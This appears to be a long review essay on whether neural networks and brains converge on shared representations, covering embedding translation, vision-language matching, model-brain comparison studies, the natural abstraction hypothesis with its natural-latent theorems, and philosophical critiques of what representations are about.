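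"Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings" presents its results as support for a "Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis," under which models with the same training goal and modality converge on a space that permits translation without matched examples. This hypothesis is stronger than the original because it requires translation to be possible, but narrower because it covers only models that share a modality and training goal. Because a translator with many adjustable parameters can reshape the representations it translates, its success shows that the two spaces share enough structure to identify which vectors belong together, but not that they have the same geometry.

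Translation worked less well in the one test with a model trained partly on images, CLIP. When Jha and colleagues translated text vectors into CLIP's space, between 0% and 35% matched the correct vector. In the other direction, the range was 0% to 72%. Both sets of vectors represented texts, so the test did not measure translation between text and images.

### Matching pictures with words

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, did attempt that step, for small sets of classes. They averaged a vision model's representations of all the images in a class, and a language model's representations of several phrases naming it. Then they discarded the labels and looked for the assignment *π* of words to image classes that makes the two sets of distances *d* agree best:

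$$\min_\pi \sum_{i,j}\left(d^{\text{image}}_{ij} - d^{\text{word}}_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\right)^2$$

In an example with three classes, the distances between images are 1.0 for cat and dog, 3.0 for cat and airplane, and 3.5 for dog and airplane. The distances between the corresponding words are 1.2, 2.9 and 3.3. When each word is matched to the correct image class, the mismatch, which is the sum of squared differences between these distances, is 0.09, counting each pair once. Swapping the words "dog" and "airplane" raises it to 6.89, but swapping "cat" and "dog" raises it only to 0.49. Similar classes are therefore harder to match correctly than very different ones, because the correct match depends on small differences in distance.

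With ten classes, there are about 3.6 million possible assignments, few enough to find the best one with certainty. Most of the vision models did better than the 10% expected by chance. The best DINOv2 model got 80% of the classes right on CIFAR-10 when paired with one language model. With another language model, it got all of them right on a set of sharper photographs of the same classes. The training method mattered more than the size of the vision model, much as in the Wikipedia experiment.

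For tests with more than ten classes, Schnaus and colleagues used the true pairing to select classes on which the two models agreed. They accurately matched some sets of up to about 40 classes this way, which shows that well-matched subsets exist but not that anyone could find them without the true pairing. They also found that adding some classes spoils the match, and that the search becomes impractical at around 100 classes.

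Not everything in the study is evidence of learning. Agreement between images and captions fell steadily as the researchers shuffled more of the pairs, but it also fell, at a lower level, for untrained vision networks and raw pixels. Pictures of related things often have similar colors, such as green backgrounds behind animals.

#### From classes to individual images

Later work aligns whole collections of images and captions. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) tested 21 pairs of vision and language models and found that vec2vec matched images with captions little better than chance. A new method did better, but after alignment an average of 15% of the candidates were still closer to an item than its true match was. The figure for CLIP, which learned from 400 million matched pairs, was 0.06%. The new method worked best for pairs of models with high scores on similarity measures such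 as CKA, so these scores are of some use in predicting whether transfer will succeed.

The aligned models could also classify images by finding the nearest class name, with an average accuracy of 47.4% on CIFAR-10. For comparison, *SOTAlign* (2026) reached 97.5% with different models, using 10,000 matched pairs and a million unmatched images and texts. Methods that used only the 10,000 pairs reached about 96%. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the models contain much more compatible information than methods without matched pairs can currently find.

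Balestriero and LeCun report the best result so far without image-text pairs. On ImageNet-100, the correct class was among their text encoder's top five guesses for 64% of images, compared with at most 56% for ordinary language models. However, their encoder learned partly from LLaVA's captions, so it had indirect access to the images.

### The claim that the hypothesis "has been validated"

Two days after Cheng and colleagues published their results, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* (Trask, 2026) argued that AI companies are spending billions of dollars to create nearly the same AI again and again. Many of the essay's predictions are conditional on the hypothesis being true, although its title presents the hypothesis as settled. Earlier that month, *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) had called the hypothesis influential but "somewhat controversial".

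Plato's Key is good evidence for the first of the hypothesis's three claims, that models are similar, at least for factual recall in language models, but it doesn't test the other two. Huh and colleagues predicted that vision and language models grow more alike as they get larger, but this experiment included no vision models and did not measure whether similarity increases with size. All 12 language models are transformers that process text from left to right, and they probably learned from much of the same web text. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that this aspect of design predicted CKA between middle layers better than a model's developer or training data did, although the results for neighbor overlap were unclear. Shared design could therefore explain part of the experiment's success.

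Trask also writes that networks are converging on "the same neurons." If they were, reordering the numbers in one representation would be enough to convert it into another. A rotation generally mixes the numbers. For example, turning (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), so what one neuron represents in the donor is spread over two in the recipient. When Dravid and colleagues matched individual neurons directly, the shared fraction shrank as models grew. Plato's Key provides no evidence for Trask's claim that training merely rediscovers 99.99% of neurons.

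Trask concludes from this figure that AI progress will probably level off once models run out of new concepts to learn. But Cheng and colleagues fitted their rotations on facts that both models could recall, and even the facts that a recipient failed to recall were ones it had stored. Because the experiment covered only facts stored in both models, it can't show how much is stored in one but not the other, let alone how much either has left to learn.

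## Dimensions shared by neural networks and brains

Artificial networks may be alike partly because they share a design, so comparing them with brains is a harder test of convergence. A brain is made of living cells, evolution shaped its design, and it learned through its own senses rather than from a dataset. If it represents images much as artificial networks do, shared computer hardware can't be the reason. Huh and colleagues mention this kind of similarity only briefly, as further support for convergence.

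Human choices could still affect the comparison, because developers may favor human-like designs and most of these experiments use photographs of things people find worth photographing.

### Predicting brain responses from a network

Most studies use an encoding model. Researchers show the same images to a person and a network, and record the person's brain activity, often with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). This measures changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of tissue, called voxels. If *X* holds the network's features for each image and *Y* the voxels' responses, ridge regression finds the weights *W* that minimize

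$$\|Y - XW\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2$$

The second term penalizes large weights. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses to images left out of the fit.

Leaving out images keeps the regression from simply memorizing responses, but a high score can still be misleading. Suppose a network has two features, and a voxel responds to four images as follows:

| Image | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Voxel |
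|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The regression predicts the voxel perfectly by giving feature 1 a weight of 0 and feature 2 a weight of 1. But the network's distances depend almost entirely on feature 1, which the voxel doesn't respond to. RSA, which has no weights to fit, gives about −0.5 with Pearson correlation and 0 with rank correlation. A high encoding score therefore shows that the network contains the information in the brain's response, possibly along with much that the brain lacks. Wider networks also give the regression more features to choose from, so a wider network can score higher without being more like a brain.

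Fitting can also hide differences between networks. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine architectures with human inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing important for recognizing objects. All nine matched the cortex's responses to 62 object images well after they had been trained and their features had been reweighted to fit the brain data.

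### Which dimensions do networks share with people?

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, asked whether the parts of a representation that recur across networks are also the parts that networks share with brains. They split each layer's representation into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. For each of these dimensions, they computed two scores:

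$$\text{universality} = \operatorname{median}(r_1, \ldots, r_m), \qquad \text{brain similarity} = \operatorname{mean}(b_1, \ldots, b_8)$$

Each *r* measures how well a regression predicts the dimension from one of the *m* other networks, and each *b* measures how well a regression predicts it from one of eight people's fMRI responses. All scores come from 872 photographs that all eight people had seen.

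This reverses the usual direction, in which researchers predict the brain from the network and the network's surplus features don't lower its score. When they predict the network from the brain, a feature with no counterpart in the brain gets a low score. In the example above, feature 2 would score 1 and feature 1 would score 0.

Chen and Bonner did this for three sets of trained networks and one untrained set. The last two columns give the rank correlation between universality and brain similarity, before and after controlling for a component's place in the order of variance:

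| What varies within the set | Networks | Dimensions | Correlation | After control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting values | 20 | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Architecture | 19 | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Training task | 9 | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Starting values, no training | 20 | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Most dimensions scored near zero on both measures, so they were specific to one network and absent from the brain data. A small subset scored high on both. Hardly any were easy to predict from brains but hard to predict from other networks, so brain-like dimensions don't seem to depend on a particular architecture or task. The pattern also held when Chen and Bonner matched dimensions one to one, without regression, so flexible fitting doesn't explain it.

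The correlations alone don't show that the shared dimensions are learned, since the untrained networks have the highest one. Random filters all respond to simple properties of an image, such as gradual changes in brightness, and so does the brain. But the most universal dimensions of trained networks had much higher brain similarity than those of untrained ones, and were more closely related to meaning. Chen and Bonner compared the 100 most universal dimensions near the output of the networks trained on different tasks with the meanings of the images' captions, and found an RSA score of 0.37. The score was 0.05 for the untrained networks' most universal dimensions and zero for the trained networks' least universal ones.

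Reducing each trained network to its ten or even five most universal dimensions left its RSA score with the brain unchanged or slightly higher. RSA depends mostly on directions with high variance, and universal dimensions tend to have high variance, so removing the others was unlikely to change the distances RSA compares by much.

Whether a dimension counts as universal also depends on which networks are compared. Chen and Bonner point out that if researchers trained every network to count red pixels, the count would be universal within that set but have little to do with brains. The trained networks in each of their main sets had learned from similar photographs. In a preliminary test, networks trained on different collections, such as faces and places, still shared some dimensions, and these were again the most brain-like.

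### Recurring dimensions in 162 vision models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, looked for recurring dimensions in a much larger and more varied set of 99 convolutional networks, 51 transformers and 12 models of other designs. They used 22,248 photographs of objects, 12 for each of 1,854 categories.

The researchers turned each model's distances into a table of similarities, *S*, and approximated it with 50 dimensions:

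$$\min_{W \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|S - WW^{\top}\|^2$$

Each column of *W* is a dimension, and each entry measures how strongly an image has it. Because no entry can be negative, dimensions can only add to the similarity between two images and can't cancel each other out, which makes them easier to interpret. For example, one dimension might have high values for animals and another for red things.

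To compare two models, the researchers paired the models' dimensions one to one and computed the squared cosine for each pair. For example, if a tiger, a lion and a locomotive have the values (2, 2, 0) on a dimension of one model and (2, 1, 0) on its partner in another, the squared cosine is 36/40, or 0.9. A dimension's universality is its average squared cosine over the 161 other models, corrected for chance by shuffling the images.

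The 8,100 universality scores ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54. Separate runs on the same model had a median agreement of only 0.84. With that as a realistic maximum, the most universal dimension reached 64% of it. Mahner and colleagues conclude that convergence is far from complete.

#### What the recurring dimensions represent

Volunteers recruited online looked at the 64 highest-scoring images for each of 1,059 dimensions and judged what the images had in common. They found no recognizable theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% grouped images by meaning, either alone or together with appearance.

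The choice of images probably helped, because images collected by the names of everyday objects differ in many ways that conceptual dimensions can capture. A second set of object photographs, with cluttered backgrounds and unusual viewpoints, gave a similar ranking of the models (0.81), but it also showed everyday objects.

Universal dimensions were no more important to a model's own similarities than dimensions peculiar to that model. When the researchers removed one dimension at a time and measured how much worse the remaining ones reproduced *S*, the loss had almost no correlation with the removed dimension's universality (0.01).

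#### Size and accuracy make no difference

Mahner and colleagues averaged the 50 scores of each model and tested what might explain the differences between models:

| Factor | Models compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 162 | correlation 0.08, not significant |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 101 | correlation −0.04, not significant |
| Architecture | 64 | no significant difference |
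| ImageNet or a larger version of it | 12 | no significant difference |
| Contrastive or other training without labels | 10 | contrastive higher, *p* = 0.065 |
| Training with or without captions | 9 | CLIP lower, *p* = 0.43 |
| Visual task, same design and images | 23 | clear difference, *p* < 0.001 |

The researchers conclude that no single factor accounts for universality. Their evidence for this is stronger for size and accuracy than for the training goal. The contrastive models scored 1.76 standard deviations higher than the others. This large difference was not statistically significant, but that may be only because there were ten models. In the last row, models trained to classify objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than models trained on tasks such as removing noise. Data can matter too, since a model trained only on faces scored 0.056, compared with 0.102 to 0.106 for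 similar models trained on diverse objects.

The first two rows count against the claim that scale drives convergence. If larger and more accurate models were converging, their dimensions should recur more often in other models, but they didn't. With 162 models, a correlation of 0.08 is compatible with a weak trend but not with a strong one. More competent models did agree more in the 78-model study, but many of its weak models had learned from synthetic images, while nearly all the trained models here had learned from photographs. Both results would make sense if networks acquire the common dimensions by learning from enough natural images, and further scaling adds few new ones.

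The test could miss convergence that occurs only among the largest models. A model scores high if it resembles the rest of the set, and most of the set is not at the frontier, so the largest models' scores could stay level or even fall as they converged on something smaller models lack. Computing universality separately within the small models and within the large ones would show whether the large ones resemble one another more than the small ones do.

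#### Monkey neurons and human judgments

Mahner and colleagues then used the 50 dimensions of each model to predict the activity of neurons in the IT cortex of two macaques. Models with higher average universality predicted it better (r = 0.74). Because every model had 50 dimensions, wider models had no advantage in the regression.

The correlation was 0.76 for human judgments of which of three objects was the odd one out. The researchers predicted these choices directly from the similarities, without fitting any weights. They got 42% of the choices right using only the more universal half of a model's dimensions, compared with 37% using the other half and 33% by guessing.

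Mahner and colleagues also examined nine models that other researchers had trained further to match human similarity judgments, and universality rose in eight of them. This is stronger evidence than the correlations because the models changed while the comparison set stayed the same. The result also fits a less Platonic explanation. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that the 162 models lean toward tasks that people find useful, so what the models share may partly reflect human interests.

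### Do larger models become more like brains?

The 162 models differ in many ways at once. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues instead trained eight versions of one design, DINOv3, varying the model's size, the length of training and the type of image (*Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, 2025). They compared the models with fMRI recordings from eight people and magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings from four others. MEG tracks brain activity more precisely in time than fMRI does.

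Four of the models differed only in size. These are their encoding scores, averaged over voxels:

| Parameters | 21 million | 86 million | 300 million | 1.1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding score | 0.096 | 0.101 | 0.105 | 0.107 |

Larger models scored higher, mainly in frontal regions far from the first stages of vision. But a 52-fold increase in size raised the score by only about 11%, and each roughly fourfold increase added less than the one before. Training made a much bigger difference, raising the average score of the largest model, which has 7 billion parameters, from 0.03 to 0.09. That is still below the smallest model's score in the table. The two analyses may not be directly comparable, but these figures aren't evidence that the trend continues to the largest model. Larger versions of DINOv3 also have wider representations, which could account for some of the small gain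 from size.

Raugel and colleagues trained three models of the same size on 10 million images each, using ordinary photographs for one, satellite images for another and microscope images of cells for the third. All three became more brain-like during training, so some of what networks share with brains seems to come from statistics that very different images have in common. All three kinds of image record the same physical world, but only the ordinary photographs show the part of it that people see. The model trained on those photographs matched the brain best, even in V1, the first visual area of the cortex.

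The models also came to match V1 early in training and frontal regions much later. The time needed to reach half the final score for a region correlated with the region's distance from V1 (0.91) and with how much its surface grows between infancy and adulthood (0.88). Raugel and colleagues see a parallel with child development. But the correlations cover at most 15 regions, and properties such as growth and distance from V1 probably vary together, so it is hard to tell which matters.

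Other research finds that better models no longer consistently match the brain more closely. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that on three benchmarks, similarity to primate vision is leveling off, and in some cases falling, as networks reach human or superhuman accuracy. According to Mineault, the decline begins at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet. Mineault also cites a study by Gokce and Schrimpf in which more training data kept improving the match with human behavior while the match with neurons leveled off.

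#### Language models

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 fMRI studies to test whether the factors that Huh and colleagues expect to cause convergence also make models more like brains. It concludes that larger models and those trained on more tasks or on several modalities generally match brains better, though not in every study. One study found that encoding scores rise with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in size adds about the same amount.

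But 22 of the 25 studies used encoding models, which can favor wide representations. One of the reviewed studies, by Lin and colleagues, controlled for this by comparing trained language models with untrained ones of the same design and width. They measured only what the trained model could predict beyond the untrained one, and the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Few of the other results on size include this control, so López-Cardona and colleagues probably give them too much weight when they count the evidence on scale as support for the hypothesis.

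In another reviewed study, Hosseini and colleagues found that a language model trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, matched brain responses almost as well as models trained on billions. Further training made the models better at predicting text but did not improve their match to brain responses. As with vision models, language models seem to acquire most of their similarity to brains early in training.

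The evidence from several languages is more favorable to the hypothesis. Zada and colleagues compared versions of BERT that were each trained on a single language. The models' representations were similar after a rotation, as in Plato's Key, and the similarity was greater between related languages. A model trained on one language could predict the brain activity of people listening to a story in another, with little loss of accuracy.

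### Where models and visual cortex differ

Mineault, a neuroscientist, treats convergence as the default and finds the exceptions more interesting. If the hypothesis held exactly for brains, neuroscientists could wait for AI to improve and then study the models. In a November 2026 debate in *The Journal of Neuroscience*, Mineault and Bing Wen Brunton disagreed about whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain how brains work, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026).

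Mineault's first exception is that networks explain only about half of the variance in the responses of IT neurons, a figure that has barely changed in ten years. The second concerns geometry, and the main evidence for it comes from Muzellec and Kar's *Reverse Predictivity* (2026). Like Chen and Bonner, they predicted network responses from brain responses, but they used recordings from neurons in macaque IT cortex. The recordings covered 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and faces, and 300 drawings and other stylized versions, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026).

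Networks that predicted about 50% of the variance in the neurons' responses often contained units that the neurons couldn't predict. Between two monkeys, prediction worked equally well in both directions. The units that the neurons could predict were also more useful for predicting behavior. Researchers can read every unit in a network but only a small sample of a monkey's neurons, which may explain part of this difference. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because a sample of one monkey's neurons was enough to predict another's.

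Mineault suggests that networks pick up many fragile features that brains ignore. In support, Muzellec and Kar found that the neurons could predict more of a network's units if its training had included images altered to fool it. Such training discourages reliance on fragile features.

Brains may also divide their capacity differently. In mouse V1, the variance along the *n*th strongest direction falls roughly as

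$$\frac{1}{n^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha \approx 1$$

The hundredth direction then has a hundredth of the variance of the first. If *α* were 2, it would have only a ten-thousandth. Stringer and colleagues, who made this measurement, argue that a smaller *α* would let tiny changes in an image cause abrupt changes in the response, while a larger one would make the response less detailed. But the brain as a whole may not have a single value of *α*. *Why all roads don't lead to Rome* (Ghosh, Chorghay and colleagues, 2025) reports that geometry varies from one stage of human visual cortex to the next. Anyone who claims that models converge on the brain's geometry therefore has to specify which part of the brain they mean.

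### Common core or common endpoint?

Chen and Bonner emphasize the dimensions that networks share with brains, but they also found that most of a network's dimensions are absent from the brain data, which is consistent with Mineault's second exception. Mineault's explanation is that a small shared core can coexist with many dimensions specific to each model, which carry little variance and so hardly affect measures such as RSA. Mahner and colleagues' results also fit a shared core, except that some of their 50 dimensions are model-specific and matter just as much to a model's similarities as the shared ones.

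For models to reach a common endpoint, their shared core would have to grow as they improve, until little else was left. In these studies, training produces a shared core, but size adds little to it. Universality doesn't increase with size among the 162 models, and brain similarity increases only slightly with size within the DINOv3 family.

*Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that different people's brain responses, once aligned, share dimensions across the full range of variance, including very weak ones. A network that had reached the same endpoint as a human brain should share many of these dimensions too. Chen and Bonner's data can't settle how many of them a network does share, because weak dimensions are hard to detect with 872 images and noisy fMRI recordings.

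Learners could share a core even if they have different endpoints. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) is named after the biological term for the world as a particular animal perceives it, given its senses and needs. The results from satellite and microscope images are at least compatible with this view, since the three models shared some structure with the brain but differed in how closely they matched it.

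*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes a stricter standard for comparing models with brains. Researchers would first establish what kind of mapping converts one animal's responses into another's, then use only that kind to map between a model and a brain, testing it in both directions. By this standard, a model that had converged on the same representation as the brain would match a monkey's responses as well as another monkey's do, but the networks that Muzellec and Kar tested do not match that well.

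## The natural abstraction hypothesis, and whether agreement shows a model of reality

If networks and brains share a core of features, the natural abstraction hypothesis may explain why. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, set it out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* in 2021, three years before the Platonic hypothesis. It holds that most details of a physical system make no difference to anything far away, so a short summary of the system is enough to predict its effects elsewhere. Many kinds of learners should therefore arrive at roughly the same summaries, and these should be the concepts that people already use, such as trees and cars.

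Wentworth's simplest example is a box of bouncing balls. Tiny uncertainties about the balls' positions grow with every collision, until nobody can predict where any one ball will be. But the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same. Anyone predicting the box's later behavior has only these three numbers to work with, whatever kind of mind they have.

The hypothesis combines three claims. The first, abstractability, is that most physical systems have short summaries of this kind. The second, human-compatibility, is that people's everyday concepts are such summaries. The third, convergence, is that many kinds of learners find them. Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the others. For example, the world could have good summaries that no person uses.

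The hypothesis matters for AI safety because people care about things like trees and other people, not about the positions of atoms. To tell an AI system what they want, they need concepts that the system shares. If the hypothesis is true, a capable system will already have a concept of a tree much like the human one, and researchers may be able to find that concept inside the system and refer to it. This would make human goals easier to specify but wouldn't make the system pursue them.

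Some human concepts are better candidates for natural abstractions than others. In the comments on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one reader points out that the concept of a tree depends mostly on trees, while the concept of justice probably also depends on human instincts and their evolutionary history. Another distinguishes a "useful" version of the hypothesis, in which good summaries exist, from a "unique" version, in which there is only one good set. Only the unique version would guarantee that an AI system's concepts match ours. A third commenter describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who track their progress by imagining a third island and following its position relative to the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge. The two groups knew the same ocean and had the same kind of brain but used different concepts to cross it.

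Wentworth replies that learners don't all need to use the same concepts. People on a tropical island may never need the concept of snow. But natural concepts are roughly discrete, so two people who both have a concept of snow have the same one. Wentworth's evidence is that people can learn what a word means from very few examples, which would be impossible if countless slightly different meanings were equally plausible. This is a good argument about people, but people have similar brains, so it is weaker when applied to AI systems.

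### Natural latents

To make the idea precise, Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, use latent variables, which are quantities that a model doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it observes. Take two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and a latent variable Λ. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda) \quad\text{(mediation)}$$

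$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \le \varepsilon \;\text{ and }\; H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{(redundancy)}$$

Mediation means that once Λ is known, one observation does not help predict the other. *H* is the remaining uncertainty about Λ, in bits, and *ε* is a small tolerance, so redundancy means that either observation is enough to work out Λ almost exactly.

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the first and second 500 flips. If the first half contains 300 heads, the second half will probably contain about 300 too. But someone who already knows that the coin lands heads 60% of the time learns nothing more about the second half from the first, so the bias satisfies mediation. Either half also reveals the bias to within about 0.02, so the bias approximately satisfies redundancy. (No finite number of flips reveals every decimal, so strictly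 only a rounded bias can satisfy the second condition. Given only the rounded bias, one half still helps slightly in predicting the other.)

Some pairs of observations have no natural latent. Suppose two weather stations each report rain on half of all days and agree on 80% of days. A weather front may explain why they agree, but it can't be inferred with certainty from either station's report, so the front fails the redundancy condition. If each observation combined the reports of hundreds of such stations, either one might be enough to infer the front almost perfectly. Wentworth and Lorell likewise recommend grouping many small observations into a few large ones.

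#### When one model's concepts translate into another's

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* introduces the problem that these conditions solve with an example. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about a series of numbers, but Alice models them as rolls of a biased die, while Bob uses a complicated neural network. Their identical predictions don't guarantee that anything in Bob's network corresponds to the die's bias in Alice's model.

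Wentworth and Lorell prove when such a correspondence is certain. They assume that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of *X*₁ and *X*₂, and that each has a latent variable that satisfies mediation. Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever such variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. If Alice's variable is natural, she can compute it from *X*₁ or from *X*₂ and always get the same value. Once Bob's variable is known, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so the value computed from one is independent of the value computed from the other. But the two values are always equal, and a quantity that is independent of itself can't vary, so Bob's variable determines Alice's.

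For the converse, suppose Bob uses *X*₁ as his latent variable. This is allowed because once *X*₁ is known, *X*₂ gives no further information about it. Alice's guarantee has to cover this case, so she must be able to compute her variable from *X*₁ alone. By the same argument, she must be able to compute it from *X*₂ alone, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

The theorem also allows for small errors. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. If every bias is equally likely, the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. The theorem then implies that any latent variable that fully explains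 the connection between the batches leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's result.

### Gaps in the theory

Critics raised several problems in 2023, and Wentworth agreed with some of them. Earlier theorems described only the information that survives over an infinite distance, but most useful concepts apply over limited distances. For example, a gear's speed matters to someone near the machine but not to someone extremely far away. A later post, also called *Natural Latents*, made this gap much smaller by introducing a framework that allows for approximation.

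The theorem doesn't account for how hard a translation is to compute, which is a more serious problem for AI safety. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but nobody without the key can read it. A human concept could likewise be a function of an AI system's internal variables without anyone being able to find that function. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

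The result also depends on how one divides the world into observations. Suppose two particles are always either both to the left of a line or both to the right. Either particle's position reveals the side, so the side is redundant information. But a physicist could instead describe the pair by its center and the distance between the particles. The distance reveals nothing about the side, so the side is no longer redundant. Wentworth replies that physics favors descriptions in terms of separate places, because influences travel locally. This rules out many strange descriptions, but physicists often find centers of mass useful too. The 2025 theorem doesn't resolve this, because it assumes that both agents divide the world in the same way.

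*Abstractions are not Natural* rejects the hypothesis more generally. But the hypothesis is hard to refute because it is worded to cover "a wide variety" of learners, so a defender can answer any counterexample by saying that it doesn't apply to all of them.

The biggest gap is experimental. Wentworth planned to simulate physical systems in detail, test whether the information that matters at a distance is low-dimensional, and check whether trained models find it. The goal was a tool that would find the natural concepts in any environment and report them in a standard form. The 2025 paper contains theorems and worked examples but no such experiments. For evidence that networks converge, it cites Huh and colleagues, among others. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that between one and ten people work on the program full-time, and it lists the 2024 Platonic paper among the program's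 outputs. The two hypotheses therefore share much of their evidence, so support for one isn't independent confirmation of the other.

### How the two hypotheses differ

| | Platonic representation hypothesis | Natural abstraction hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| What learners share | Similarities between pairs of inputs | Summary variables, such as a coin's bias |
| Why they share it | Many tasks, large capacity and a preference for simple solutions | Only a few facts about a system matter far away |
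| Effect of model size | Larger models agree more | No specific prediction |
| Main test so far | Comparing trained networks | Theorems and worked examples |
| What the main proof assumes | Observations that lose no information | Equal predictions and the same division into parts |

Two models can have the same latent but put different distances between the things they represent. Suppose three coins land heads 10%, 50% and 80% of the time. One model represents each coin by its bias, as 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, so the second coin's nearest neighbor is the third. Another represents each coin by the square of its bias, as 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the second coin's nearest neighbor is the first. Either number determines the other, so this result would count as a success for natural abstraction, even though the nearest-neighbor measure that Huh and colleagues used would count it as a mismatch.

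Two models can also agree on distances without having found a useful summary. If both stored every flip and compared sequences flip by flip, their kernels would be identical, but neither would have separated the bias from the noise. Models can also agree because they share data. Two models trained on the same photographs might both group them by the photographer's watermark, and their agreement would not be evidence about the things in the pictures.

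One advantage of natural latents over the derivation based on PMI is that they don't require a caption to contain everything in a picture. In the earlier world of four scenes, captions say only "coast" or "city." Both the picture and the caption show whether a scene is a coast or a city. Once that is known, the caption doesn't help tell a beach from a harbor. The distinction between coast and city is therefore a natural latent, but the one between beach and harbor is not. This fits the evidence that vision and language models share mainly coarse distinctions.

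But the theorem doesn't explain why separately trained vision and language models agree. It requires both models to make the same predictions about the same two observations, and a model trained only on pictures makes no predictions about captions. One could apply the theorem to two parts of an image for the vision model and two parts of a text for the language model, but then the models wouldn't share any observations. Explaining their agreement this way would require an extra assumption, for example that the parts of an image and the parts of a text have the same natural latent.

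### What a representation is about

Two models that agree on either distances or latents might still not represent the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML*, which the philosophers Gilad Landau and Aviv Keren presented at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2026, makes this point using the philosopher Jerry Fodor's "disjunction problem".

Suppose a certain state occurs in someone's brain whenever they see a dog, and sometimes when they see a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it might represent "dog, or horse in poor light" and never be mistaken. The correlations are the same either way, so we can't tell from them which is right. We also can't tell whether the state is about the dog, the light the dog reflects or the image on the retina, since all of these occur together.

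Kernels have the same limitation. If two vision models both place horses photographed at dusk among the dogs, the shared mistake raises their agreement just as a shared correct grouping would. Comparing models across modalities narrows the possible explanations a little. A language model takes no images as input, so patterns of light alone can't explain what its representations have in common with a vision model's. The similarity could still come from dogs themselves, from what people call a dog, or from what people typically photograph and describe as a dog.

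Landau and Keren suggest looking at how a system uses its internal states. On one influential view, a state represents dogs if its function is to help the system respond to dogs, and evolution determines this function. AI systems would then have no representations, because they didn't evolve. Neither would Swampman, the philosopher Donald Davidson's imaginary copy of a person created by lightning in a swamp. Landau and Keren prefer Nicholas Shea's version, in which a system can also acquire functions by learning from success and failure.

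To show that a model represents something, researchers would then have to identify the part of the model that carries the information, show that it helps the model succeed at a task, and trace how later parts use it. The experiment that replaced "Germany" with "France" inside a language model is a step in this direction, because the model used the transferred representation to answer a question.

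Landau and Keren make a weaker supporting argument when they cite Gröger and colleagues as evidence that the disjunction problem has practical consequences. They reason that apparent agreement can reflect accidental correlations. But that study corrected for accidental agreement, and you couldn't tell from even a perfectly corrected score whether a state represents dogs or pictures of dogs. The disjunction problem also applies to human minds, so it can't show that models fail to represent the world, only that agreement isn't enough to establish that they do.

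#### Dragons and warm water

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that models trained on different kinds of data share structure. They distinguish this from four further claims: that the shared structure is growing, that it is accurate, that it is becoming more accurate, and that it captures the fundamental structure of reality. They reject only the last claim and take no position on the other three.

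Their clearest counterexample is the dragon. A model of English places "dragon" near "serpent" and "monster," and a model of Portuguese places the corresponding word near "serpente" and "monstro." Pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents and monsters too. The structure is the same in each case, even though dragons don't exist.

Other words refer to something real but partly describe the observer. If one hand has been in warm water and the other in cold, the same room-temperature water feels cold to the first and hot to the second. Some apparent facts also depend on the choice of scale. A rise from 5 to 10 degrees Celsius looks like a doubling, but in Fahrenheit the same rise is from 41 to 50. Such descriptions don't correspond to anything fundamental, but models could still agree on them because people use them.

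These examples are convincing against the claim about fundamental reality, but Huh and colleagues defined the endpoint of convergence more modestly, as the probabilities of events in the world. Stories and paintings of dragons are events too, so a defender can include dragons in the shared model, but must then admit that much of what the model describes is human culture.

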